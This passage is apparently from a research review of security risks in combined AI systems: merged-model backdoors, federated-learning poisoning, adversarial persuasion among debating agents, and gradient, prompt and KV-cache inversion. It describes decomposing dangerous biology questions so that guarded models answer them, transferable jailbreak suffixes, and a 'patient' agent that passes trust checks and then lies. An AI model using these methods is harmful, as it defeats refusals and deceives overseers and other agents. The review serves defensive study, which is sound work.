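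The gain was smaller when the weak model could already do much of the task. Mixtral's success rate rose from 25% alone to 31% with Claude 3 Opus. For tasks with no obvious way to divide them, the researchers had the weak model invent related but harmless problems and the capable model solve them. The weak model then used the solutions as worked examples. On a set of malicious scripts, this raised Mixtral's success rate from 11% to 22%.

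GPT-4 graded the code in these experiments, and a language model wrote the tasks, so the exact rates may be inaccurate. The jump from 3% to 43% is probably too large to be an effect of the grading.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, later tested the same strategy on harder questions. They selected 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that weak models usually got wrong and well-guarded models refused to answer. GPT-5 answered correctly 1.3% of the time when asked directly, and 19% under the best of four jailbreaks. When a weak model broke the questions into innocent-looking parts and combined the replies, the rate was 45%, or 51% after the researchers trained the weak model to choose better parts. Some of these correct answers will be lucky guesses, and answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than carrying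 out an attack.

Splitting the questions added little for models that rarely refused. OpenAI's o3-mini already answered 78% correctly when asked directly, and splitting raised this only to 81% or 82%. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best jailbreak did slightly better than splitting. Splitting helps most against models that refuse firmly, so it may become more important as developers get better at stopping jailbreaks.

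A filter that checks one request at a time has little to catch here. Brown and colleagues propose that providers track each user's requests over time and look for a harmful pattern, and found this promising. But this relies on each user keeping to one account, and a user can open several. Someone who spreads the requests across several providers would be even harder to notice, because no provider would see the whole pattern.

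### Losing safety by accident

Even without an attacker, people who merge models worry that merging will weaken safety. The evidence is mixed, and much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what is merged.

Merging models that all refuse harmful requests usually seems to leave the refusals in place. In Li and colleagues' control runs, merges of unmodified models scored about the same as their sources, and the Llama 2 merge was safer than either of its sources. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), a paper on attacks that transfer between merged models, reports that ten pairings of five models produced no harmful answers in its control runs. Both sets of tests used plain requests from AdvBench, which are easy to recognise as harmful, so they could miss a subtler loss of safety.

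Merging a model with a less safe one can make it less safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blends instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from, which have had no such training. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell towards its level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and the merged model is at least as safe. That is reasonable if the concern is what a determined misuser could obtain, but less reassuring for a company that expects its chatbot to avoid toxic language as well as the tuned model does.

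Safety can also go wrong through too much refusal. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged a component trained to refuse jailbreaks with one trained to classify requests by their safety. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, but their classification accuracy fell to 12.9% or less. The refusal training had changed the weights more, so its task vector was larger and dominated the merge. The two task vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they were not cancelling each other.

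Merging can also restore safety. Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, so Farn, Su and colleagues, in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, propose averaging the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning to keep both the new skill and its original safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* reports that a similar method made medical and financial models substantially safer, with little or no loss of expertise.

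None of these accidents was as harmful as the engineered cases. Li and colleagues' ordinary merges had harmful scores between 1.9% and 24%, while the sabotaged ones had scores between 71.9% and 85.4%. An ordinary merge can weaken safety when one of its parts is less safe, but a large increase in harmful scores after merging parts that all passed their tests is a reason to suspect tampering.

### Testing the finished combination

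If the second premise is the problem, developers can test the combined system itself instead of relying on that premise. Both Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues recommend this for merged models, and the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls for adversarial testing because combining weights may create weaknesses. Such a test would expose TrojanMerge immediately, since the merged model answers most harmful requests without any trigger.

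Testing the finished merge would work less well against SMOKE, because the merged model misbehaves mainly when the trigger is present and the tester doesn't know the trigger. BEAT scored highly on merged models, but it inspects requests as they arrive, and Chen and colleagues gave it 100 requests that contained the trigger. It could therefore help an operator block an attack in progress, but it would not help a developer find the backdoor before release. Testing the finished merge doesn't depend on the second premise, but it still depends on the third.

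The amount of testing needed depends on who does it. A developer who merges three models has to test only the result, and retest it after changing a component or a coefficient. A platform that wanted to certify its models as safe to combine would have far more to test. Ten compatible models can form 45 pairs and 1,013 different groups of two or more. Twenty models can form more than a million groups, and each group can be merged with different algorithms and coefficients. Chen and colleagues count more than 160 published merges derived from a single Qwen model.

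When models stay separate, the developer usually cannot test the finished combination, because the user assembles it in private. The developer can only test the model with likely partners. Jones and colleagues tested eight models on the insecure-code task, each alone and with three capable partners, and had 12,000 outputs to grade. They used GPT-4 as the grader because paying experts would have been prohibitively expensive. They also point out that testing never finishes, because each new model can be combined with all the models already available.

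## Joint decisions with dishonest or correlated members

People often combine many contributions, hoping that individual errors will cancel out. For example, a server averages updates from thousands of phones, three models vote on an answer, or several agents discuss a question until they agree. The result can still be wrong if some members submit deliberately false contributions, or if most of them share a weakness.

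### How one participant can steer an average

*Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical use of federated learning. A hospital has too few lung cancer scans to train a good detector, so it trains one jointly with other hospitals. Training takes many rounds, and in each round a server averages the hospitals' weight updates.

Suppose 100 hospitals take part, and the 99 honest ones all propose changing a certain weight by +1. A dishonest hospital wants the average to be −1. It sends −199, because (99 × 1 − 199) / 100 = −1. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works for any weighted average. If participant i sends Vᵢ and has weight λᵢ, the last participant can force any result U by sending

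Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

To produce U exactly, the attacker must know what everyone else sent. Without that knowledge, the attacker can still dominate the average with a very large update in roughly the right direction. The attacker may want to make the model useless for everyone, which researchers call untargeted poisoning, or to plant a backdoor.

### Rules that limit outliers

The server could instead select the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this withstands one Byzantine participant but not two. One of the two sends an extreme update, which moves the overall average far from the honest updates. The other sends exactly that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server selects it.

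Krum, a rule for combining participants' updates, ignores updates that are far from the others. Let n be the number of participants and f the largest number that may be Byzantine. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest total. It requires n ≥ 2f + 3, so each total covers at least f + 1 neighbours. An attacker has at most f − 1 fellow attackers, so at least two of these neighbours must be honest, even if all the attackers send the same update. An attacker's update can therefore be selected only if it is close to honest ones.

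Other rules treat each weight separately. The median takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest. Suppose four honest participants propose 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3 for one weight, and an attacker sends −10. The plain average is −1.2, so the model moves in the wrong direction. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all give 0.9, close to the honest average of 1.0.

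Krum's guarantee also requires the honest updates to agree closely. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the condition as

2(n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)) · σ² < ‖g‖²

Here g is the update that perfect information would give, and σ² is the average squared distance of an honest update from g. With 100 participants, 20 of them Byzantine, σ must be less than about 1/36 of the length of g. Updates from hospitals with different patients will rarely agree that closely.

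Krum can greatly reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports 46.9% accuracy for Krum and 86.6% for plain averaging in an image-classification test with 1,000 participants whose data differed. Krum keeps one participant's update and discards what the others learned. Multi-Krum, which averages several selected updates, reached 86.2%, and the trimmed mean matched plain averaging.

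### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

A careful attacker avoids looking like an outlier. If the attacker in the toy case sends 0.8 instead of −10, its update exactly matches an honest one. The two identical updates have the lowest Krum score, so the server moves the weight by 0.8, a fifth less than the honest average. One such round does little harm, but training can take hundreds of rounds, and the harm can add up.

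*Fall of Empires* (2019) describes a more damaging version in which several attackers who know the honest updates all send the same small step in the opposite direction. Krum favors updates that are close to others, so these identical updates improve one another's scores. Under certain conditions, the server selects one of them and moves the model backwards. This is easiest when honest updates vary widely, because a small backward step can then fall within their range.

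The attackers may not even need to communicate with each other. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which each compromised device computes an honest update and shifts it in a harmful direction. The device estimates how large a shift will look normal from the round-to-round changes in the shared model, which every participant can see. The table shows results on handwritten digits with 20% of participants malicious.

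| Method used by the server | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy lost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.0% | 81.4 points |
| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 points |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 points |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 points |
| SignGuard | 95.3% | 81.2 points |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 points |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 points |

SignGuard and FLAME are newer defences that filter out suspicious updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) classes them separately from rules like the median, which reduce the influence of outliers without having to identify anyone. On this task, the two filters did barely better than no defence, while the older rules limited the damage considerably.

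FLTrust did best. The server computes its own update from a small trusted dataset and gives less weight to participants whose updates point in a different direction. Mouri and colleagues object that federated learning is supposed to keep clients' data off the server. That restriction matters for medical scans, but for many tasks a company could label a few examples of its own without using any client's data.

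A malicious participant can also adapt its updates by testing the shared model after each round to estimate how much of its contribution was accepted. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) describes this attack and reports that robust aggregation rules remained vulnerable to it in experiments.

### How realistic are these attacks?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research exaggerates the danger of poisoning in federated learning by assuming that the attacker controls up to a quarter of the participants. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, so a quarter would be about 250 million phones. The researchers tested untargeted poisoning with far fewer attackers and concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice.

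Their evidence is strong for systems with some protection. Even when 1% of participants were compromised, attacks on robust rules lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. A simple cap on the size of each update, like the norm clipping tested on merged models, worked as well as more elaborate rules. They consider attacks by hospitals or banks particularly unlikely, because contracts bind these participants and professionals maintain their software.

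The conclusion is less convincing for plain averaging, the only rule that Shejwalkar and colleagues found in real applications. When one participant in 10,000 sent crafted updates, accuracy on a handwriting task fell from 83.4% to 73.4%. Accuracy fell by at most two points when one participant in 1,000 corrupted only their own training data.

The attack by Mouri and colleagues partly counters this argument. An attacker wouldn't have to run a network of 200,000 devices to control a fifth of a million participants, because malware could infect the phones and each would then attack alone. But the malware would still have to reach that many phones. The results in the table show how weak several defences are once an attacker has that many participants, but give little evidence of how often this will happen.

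Backdoors may be the more realistic threat. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested six backdoor attacks with 1% to 10% of participants malicious. The server chose 10 of 100 participants at random in each round, and the participants differed in their data, computing power and connections. Random selection seriously hinders attacks that need several malicious participants in the same round. An attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 participants to hold at least four of the ten places in 99% of rounds.

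Several of these attacks looked strong almost everywhere under the usual laboratory assumptions, but their results depended on the task under more realistic ones. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, one attack remained effective while three others stayed weak. On shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate at a single setting, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice. On image and text tasks, several attacks still succeeded at high rates. Chen and colleagues used plain averaging without a robust defence, so these results do not show how the attacks would fare against one. They also reviewed nine industrial platforms, and only those from IBM and Alibaba listed a robust rule such as Krum.

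### Privacy hides updates from inspection

Robust rules usually require each participant's individual update, but an update can reveal details of the data behind it. Some systems therefore use secure aggregation, which reveals only the total to the server. Suppose two hospitals want to send 3 and 5. They privately agree on a random number, say 40. One adds it and sends 43, and the other subtracts it and sends −35. Neither number alone reveals the hospital's original value, but the server can add them to get 8 and then compute the average. With more participants, each pair can agree on its own random number.

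The server then can't inspect individual updates, so it can't measure the distances that Krum needs or sort values to find a median. If a dishonest hospital sends −199, the server sees only an unusual total. As a partial remedy, each participant can prove cryptographically that its hidden update is below a size limit without revealing it. This stops participants from scaling up their updates, but an attacker who stays within the spread of honest updates would still pass.

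Krum's guarantee also becomes harder to obtain if participants add random noise to their updates for differential privacy, because the noise increases σ in its condition.

Researchers who study attacks often assume secure aggregation to explain why a server would not notice an enormous update. Chen and colleagues found that five of the nine industrial platforms did not offer secure aggregation. In their experiments, scaled-up updates also reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, so an operator might detect the attack from that drop.

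### When voters share a weakness

A vote limits the influence of each model, since an extreme answer counts no more than a mild one. Suppose three models each fail on 10% of inputs, independently of one another. The majority fails when two or all three of them do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three models each fail on 10% of inputs and their failures are independent, a majority vote fails on 2.8%. If all three fail on the same inputs, the vote still fails on 10%. Partial overlap also removes much of the benefit. If half of each model's failures come from a weakness that all three share, and the rest are independent, the majority fails on about 5.8% of inputs.

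An attacker can search for weaknesses that models share. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* describes an attack that adds a suffix, a string of text, to the end of a harmful request to make a model answer it. The attacker knows the victim's base model, but not which fine-tuned models the victim merged or how. The attacker builds other merged models from the same base and improves the suffix against whichever one resists it best. A suffix that works on that model is likely to work on merged models the attacker has never seen.

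For each of six base models, the researchers fine-tuned five versions for different tasks. They searched for a suffix that made a merge of three versions comply with harmful requests, then tested it on a merge of the other two. The suffix succeeded on 61% to 89% of harmful requests, depending on the base model. When they varied the merging algorithm, success stayed between 57% and 69%. A filter for unnatural text made no difference. On one Llama model, the best of six defences reduced success only from 66% to 55%.

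The suffix also beat older attacks, but the comparison somewhat favors it. The researchers prepared most of the older attacks on the base model and their own on merged models, which resemble the targets more closely.

The suffix was much less effective on merges built from a different base model. Developers who want independent votes should therefore choose models with different bases, because three fine-tuned versions of one model may behave almost like a single voter. The evidence is indirect because the researchers attacked individual merged models, not votes. They also used older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

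Voting can help an attacker whose method works more than half the time. The suffix succeeded 68% of the time on merges of Llama-3-8B. If it succeeded at that rate independently on each of three models, it would succeed on a majority of them about 76% of the time.

### Agents that persuade one another

When agents discuss a question before answering, one agent's mistake can spread to the whole group. idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), a press release on research at the German security institute CISPA, quotes the researcher Samira Abedini on how this could happen. In an open network, agents from different companies might work together, and one company could configure its agent to push the group towards a decision that benefits the company. The agent would do this by continuing to argue, without taking over the other agents or changing their instructions.

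Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe such discussions with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists developed for human groups. In the simple form that *Opinion Control under Adversarial Network Perturbation* (2023) uses, a member's next opinion is a mixture of their own initial view and the current opinions of the people they listen to. Abedini and colleagues also let each agent keep part of its current opinion:

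bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

Agent i starts with the view sᵢ and holds the opinion bᵢ(t) after round t. γᵢ is its attachment to its initial view, and αᵢ is its reluctance to change its current opinion. It gives agent j a share wᵢⱼ of its trust, and these shares add up to 1.

Suppose 0 stands for the right answer and 1 for the attacker's answer. The honest agents start at 0, the attacker never moves from 1, and each honest agent gives the attacker a quarter of its trust and the other honest agents the rest. With α = 0, the honest agents settle at the value b that satisfies

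b = (1 − γ)(0.25 + 0.75b)

With no attachment to their initial view, the honest agents move to 0.25 after one round and 0.44 after two, and eventually reach 1. The attacker can pull them all the way to 1 with only a quarter of the trust because they pass its influence on to each other and nothing pulls them back towards 0. With an attachment of 0.1 they settle at about 0.69, and with 0.5 at 0.2.

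This assumes that every agent receives messages from every other agent. In a star-shaped network, the outer agents communicate only with a central one, as when an orchestrator directs a team. The table shows where the honest agents settle in each arrangement. For the star, it shows the position of the honest outer agents. When the attacker is an outer agent, the honest centre gives the attacker a quarter of its trust.

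| Attachment to initial view | Attacker at the centre of a star | All agents connected | Attacker at the edge of a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

An attacker at the centre has the most influence because the outer agents receive messages only from the central agent. An attacker at the edge has to persuade the central agent before it can influence the other outer agents.

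Abedini and colleagues tested the theory with six language models on 200 multiple-choice questions, half about common sense and half about choosing a software tool. The agents talked for ten rounds and, after each one, reported how likely they thought each answer was. The fitted equations accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in these reports, depending on the language model and the question set. When fitted to only the first seven rounds, the equations accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. Those rounds are fairly easy to predict, since opinions usually settle within ten rounds.

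The effect of the attacker's position is better evidence, because the theory predicts the order of the results in advance. Attack success here means the share of honest agents that switch from the right answer to a wrong one, on questions the group gets right without an attacker. In groups of six, attack success averaged 65% with the attacker at the centre, 33% with everyone connected and 24% with the attacker at the edge.

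### Three ways to protect the group

Developers can make honest agents harder to sway, for instance by instructing them to check a claim before accepting it. In the experiments, firmer and more persuasive honest agents generally reduced attack success, though hardly at all for the smallest model, Ministral 3 14B. But firm agents also resist good arguments, so the group may fail to agree, and an honest agent that is stubborn and wrong can mislead the others.

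Adding honest agents dilutes the attacker's influence but requires more computation. Increasing the group from four agents to eight generally lowered attack success, but helped least when the attacker was at the centre. Dilution works only if the attacker's share of trust shrinks as the group grows. If a persuasive attacker keeps a quarter of everyone's trust, honest agents with an attachment of 0.1 still settle at 0.69, however many there are.

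The remaining option is to trust the attacker less, which requires a way to recognise it. Abedini and colleagues have the system's owner occasionally ask questions with known answers. The owner scores the answer each agent gives before any discussion and attaches a trust score to that agent's messages. The other agents are instructed to rely on peers with high scores. Like FLTrust's dataset, the known answers are trusted information that the owner has to supply from outside the group.

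In one version of this defence, the owner sets the scores permanently using ten warm-up questions. In another, the owner keeps updating them using a random fifth of the later questions. The table shows attack success rates for an ordinary attacker and for a patient one, who answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts lying afterwards.

| Language model | No defence, ordinary attacker | Warm-up, ordinary attacker | Warm-up, patient attacker | Warm-up and updates, patient attacker |
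|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up works well against an ordinary attacker but backfires badly against a patient one, because the other agents have been told to believe that attacker. Updating the scores reverses much of this effect. Even so, with three of the five language models, the patient attacker did better against this defence than an ordinary attacker did against no defence.

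Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case, since the attacker knew which questions were in the warm-up. Random updates are harder to anticipate, but they work only if the attacker also lies on the questions that the owner checks. An agent that lies only about the one decision its owner cares about could keep a high score.

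## Private data in the gradients, activations and caches that models exchange

In federated learning, split inference and shared caching, participants keep their data and exchange only numbers computed from it. The data stays private only if a recipient can't recover it from those numbers, and in several common arrangements a recipient can.

### Reading an input out of a gradient

In federated learning, the numbers are gradients, or weight changes made from them. A gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss, its measure of error, changes as each weight changes. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, start from a case in which the gradient gives away the input exactly. Take a neuron that multiplies its inputs x by weights and adds a bias. Let δ be the error signal, the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. Then

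gradient for the weights = δ · x
gradient for the bias = δ

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns x. Suppose a hospital trains on one patient, aged 60 with 3 earlier hospital stays, and δ is 0.2. The hospital sends a weight gradient of (12, 0.6) and a bias gradient of 0.2. The server divides and gets (60, 3). This works whenever the neuron is active for that patient and δ is not zero.

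Training on several records at once mixes their values in the gradient. If the batch also includes a patient aged 40 with 7 stays and an error signal of 0.6, that patient's weight gradient is (24, 4.2). The server then receives the sums, (36, 4.8) and 0.8, and dividing the first by the second gives (45, 6), a 45-year-old with 6 stays. The server's operator can't tell from these numbers that no such patient exists.

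### Searching for an input that fits

Most networks don't allow such a simple division, so attackers search instead. The method dates from *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient that the noise would produce in the shared model, and adjusts the noise until its gradient matches the observed one:

min over x of d(∇L(x, y), g) + λR(x)

Here g is the observed gradient, x the attacker's guess, y its label and d a measure of distance. R penalises guesses that don't look like natural images, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Attackers can often work out the label separately. Gradient inversion is the term for any attempt to recover data from gradients.

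Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, compared this search with two alternatives. One uses an image generator to produce the guesses, which gives sharper pictures but needs a trained generator, extra data or an outdated type of network. In the other, the server tampers with the model so that the gradients reveal more. They judged the plain search the most practical because it needs no such help, but its reconstructions were poor. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved a bound on the reconstruction error. One term in the bound grows with the square root of the batch size (the number of examples behind each gradient) and of the image resolution, so going from 1 image to 16 quadruples that term.

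### Does the search work on modern models?

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, conclude that reconstructing images from gradients is improbable in modern configurations if the server follows the protocol. Their test conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the labels and, in most tests, had a gradient computed from a single image. Of five modern image classifiers in their standard form, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable image, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the reconstruction to noise. The attacks failed completely against three object detectors under normal training.

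A failed attack may only reflect a poor search, so Valadi and colleagues moved in steps along a straight line from random noise to the true image. At each point, they compared the step towards the image with ten random steps of the same size to see which most improved the gradient match. For the three detectors, at least one random step did better in 88% to 97% of the comparisons, so the match gives an attacker starting from noise almost no guidance. For two classifiers adapted to small images, the step towards the true image was nearly always best, yet the attack still failed, possibly because many different images produce nearly the same gradient in those models.

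Small design choices in the network changed whether the search worked. Two versions of the older ResNet18 network differ mainly in whether they normalise before or after each convolution. The search failed on one but worked on the other, even with 16 small images per batch. Images also became fully reconstructable from Swin-T and its successor when the researchers adapted those networks to low-resolution pictures.

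These results are good evidence that not every gradient exposes a photograph, but they have limits. Valadi and colleagues used one target image per setting and judged success partly by eye. They excluded attackers who have learned what the data typically looks like, though they cite GradViT, an attack that uses such knowledge to reconstruct larger images. They also warn that common medical-imaging setups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the configurations that leaked. Several of them work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software.

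### A server that cheats

Diana and colleagues consider a dishonest server and attack tables of records, where a wrong reconstruction is hard to spot. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so each neuron responds only to records beyond a different threshold. In the toy case, one neuron might respond to both patients and its neighbour only to the 40-year-old. Subtracting the neighbour's gradients from the first neuron's leaves (12, 0.6) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias, and dividing the first by the second again gives (60, 3).

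The server still has to confirm that only one record lies between two thresholds. To do so, it changes the model's final layer each round, which changes the error signals. A single record's contribution then changes in size but not direction, while the direction of a mixture changes. The server can therefore certify each recovered record by checking that the direction stays the same.

On a client with 2,048 income records, all in one batch, the attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and verified them in the twelfth. An earlier attack took 20 rounds, even with an ideal setting that a real attacker would not know. After four rounds, the earlier attack had nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones and could not tell them apart.

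The table compares the assumptions.

| | Valadi and colleagues | Guo and colleagues, plain search | Diana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Follows the protocol | Follows the protocol | Sends a manipulated model |
| Batch size | Mostly 1 | Varied; larger batches leak less | 2,048 |
| Model | Modern classifiers and detectors, plus ResNet18 | Image classifiers | Small fully connected network |
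| Data | Images | Images | Mainly tables of records |
| Outcome | Mostly noise | Low-quality images | Every record recovered |

The findings are compatible because large batches protect against a server that only observes, but not against one that can choose the model's weights. Guo and colleagues consider manipulated models impractical because clients can detect them, and recommend that clients inspect each model they receive. Inspection would probably catch this attack, since a thousand neurons with identical weights are easy to spot. But Diana and colleagues assume that clients don't check, and a client that trusts its server has little reason to.

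Two healthcare providers in Sweden used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the Swedish privacy regulator found that the shared weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. The project used tables of records, so evidence about gradient inversion on photographs doesn't settle whether the regulator was too cautious.

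### What gradient defences cost

Some protection comes from ordinary training choices, such as using larger batches or letting each client train for several steps before it sends anything. Guo and colleagues also found that when clients shared only adapter gradients, attackers could reconstruct small images but not large ones. Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, would restrict the attacker further.

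Adding noise for differential privacy gives a formal guarantee but makes the model worse. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, show why training longer doesn't remove the damage. As the model improves, the true gradient shrinks, but the noise stays the same size and eventually dominates. For well-behaved (strongly convex) loss functions, they bound the lasting gap in loss by

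ηla²σ² / 2c

where η is the learning rate, a the cap on each gradient's size and σ the noise scale. The constants l and c describe how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the noise quadruples the bound.

One paper proposes adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient and in proportion to its size. If the gradient is (3, 0), the client might add noise of (0, 4) and send (3, 4). If the gradient shrinks to (0.3, 0), the noise shrinks to (0, 0.4) and the client sends (0.3, 0.4). In both cases, the component along the true gradient is unchanged. In the paper's experiments on photographs and chest X-rays, this method balanced accuracy and protection better than existing defences. The paper proves protection against reconstruction, which is a narrower guarantee than differential privacy.

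### Recovering prompts from activations

Split-inference systems such as PETALS let volunteers pool their graphics cards to run models that none could run alone, with each volunteer handling some of the layers. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider a participant who computes their layers correctly but keeps a copy of the activations they receive. The model is public, so the attacker knows the weights of all the earlier layers.

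The attacker first searches for an input whose activations match the recorded ones, as in gradient inversion, but keeps the search close to the numerical representations of real tokens. Without that constraint, the search tends to end at inputs that correspond to no text. The attacker then chooses the tokens one at a time from left to right, which is possible because the activation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. At each position, the attacker tries about 20 candidates, half of them close to the search result and half suggested by a small language model, and keeps the one whose activation best matches the recorded one.

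Qu and colleagues split the 80 layers of Llama-65B evenly among several participants, with the user running the first part. The table shows the results on airline reviews.

| Attacker's position | Layers to invert | Tokens recovered | Names and other key terms fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second of four | 20 | 92.0% | 75.3% |
| Third of four | 40 | 90.5% | 68.8% |
| Last of four | 60 | 88.4% | 66.1% |
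| Last of five | 64 | 87.5% | 65.5% |

The best earlier method recovered 22.8% of tokens from the last of four positions. Depth therefore offers little protection, even though each layer makes the calculation harder to reverse. The lower rate for names matters more for privacy. In one example, the attack reproduced most of a review almost word for word but got the flight number wrong.

Keeping the adapters private didn't help much either. An attacker who knew the base model but not the adapter weights in the earlier layers alternated between guessing the prompt and guessing the adapters, and still recovered 85.4% of tokens from Guanaco-65B, a chatbot built on Llama.

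### Activations that carry less

Participants can add random noise to their activations before passing them on. At a noise level of 1, the attack still recovered 79.5% of tokens, while the model's text became severely worse. Rounding the activations to 8 bits barely hindered the attack, and rounding to 4 bits hindered it but also badly damaged the output. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, would hide the activations but is far too slow for models of this size. Qu and colleagues advise users to work only with participants they trust and to keep sensitive information out of their prompts.

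Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, instead train small modules that remove information about the prompt before it leaves the user's device. The device runs the model's first four layers, with one module after each, and a cloud server runs the rest. During training, an adversary tries to recover the prompt, and the modules learn to prevent this without degrading the model's predictions.

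A module's form affects whether it removes private information. Many adapters add a small correction to the activations, which an attacker can undo. If a module adds a tenth of every number to itself, dividing by 1.1 restores the original. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that small, predictable corrections of this kind remove no information. Such an adapter can therefore learn to defeat the adversary it is trained against while leaving the private data recoverable. In their tests, adapters of this kind reduced the training adversary's recovery to about 50% of tokens, but a new attacker trained afterwards recovered more than 85%.

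One proposed defense adds modules that compress the activations, for example by reducing 4,096 numbers to 512 and expanding them again. The lost information is mostly about rare words such as drug names, because common words need less space. The modules reduced recovery of sensitive tokens by 15% to 35% and added less than 9% to the response time. The gain is modest, and stronger compression would reduce quality further. The server needs information about the prompt to predict the next word, so no module can remove all of it and still be useful.

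### Three ways to read a KV cache

A KV cache holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer of the model. Storing them saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for each new word. Caches can take up many gigabytes, so operators often move them between machines unencrypted. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) points out that this happens even in services that run the model inside protected hardware, because the cache doesn't fit there. The company that runs the data centre can then read it.

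Luo and colleagues tested three attacks for someone who has both the cache and the model's weights:

- Inversion reverses the multiplication that produced the keys and values. It needs the cache from the first layer and usually an older model design, because newer designs compress the keys and values in ways that can't be undone uniquely.
- Collision runs candidate tokens through a local copy of the model and compares the results with the stolen cache. The right token stands out because its keys are much closer to the stolen ones. The attacker then moves to the next position. The cache of any single layer is enough.
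- Injection loads the stolen cache into the model and asks it to repeat what it has read.

The table shows how close in meaning the recovered text was to the original, on a scale where 1 is identical and unrelated text scores below 0.1. The collision figures are for an attacker who has also studied how the model's cache responds to known inputs.

| Model under attack | Weights the attacker has | Inversion, first layer | Collision, last layer | Injection, all layers |
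|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | The same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | The same | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B | The public base model's | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B's | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Collision is the most serious of these attacks because it works on modern models and takes seconds. Without the extra study, it scored between 0.45 and 0.92 on unmodified models. Its main limit is that an attacker with weights from a separately trained model recovers nothing, even if that model has the same size and a similar name (bottom row). Keeping the weights secret would therefore help, but the company running the service often has them, and many services use public models.

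### Protecting stored and shared caches

Adding noise is a poor defence here. Luo and colleagues set the differential-privacy parameter ε to 10⁸ because stricter settings left the model almost useless. At that value, the formal guarantee is meaningless. Even so, the reading-comprehension score of LLaMA-3.2-1B fell from 45.7% to 25.8%, while the strongest collision attack still scored at least 0.97. The reading-comprehension score of LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 70.8% to 2.6%.

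KV-Cloak, the defence proposed in the same paper, scrambles the cache with secret matrices and shuffles the order of the tokens within each block. The operator can reverse this exactly, so accuracy hardly changes, and all three attacks did no better than chance against it. It adds about 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, compared with about 3,000 for AES, a standard encryption method. The AES figure comes from an unoptimised implementation, so it may overstate how slow AES is. KV-Cloak has had far less scrutiny than AES, and it fails if anyone learns the secret matrices.

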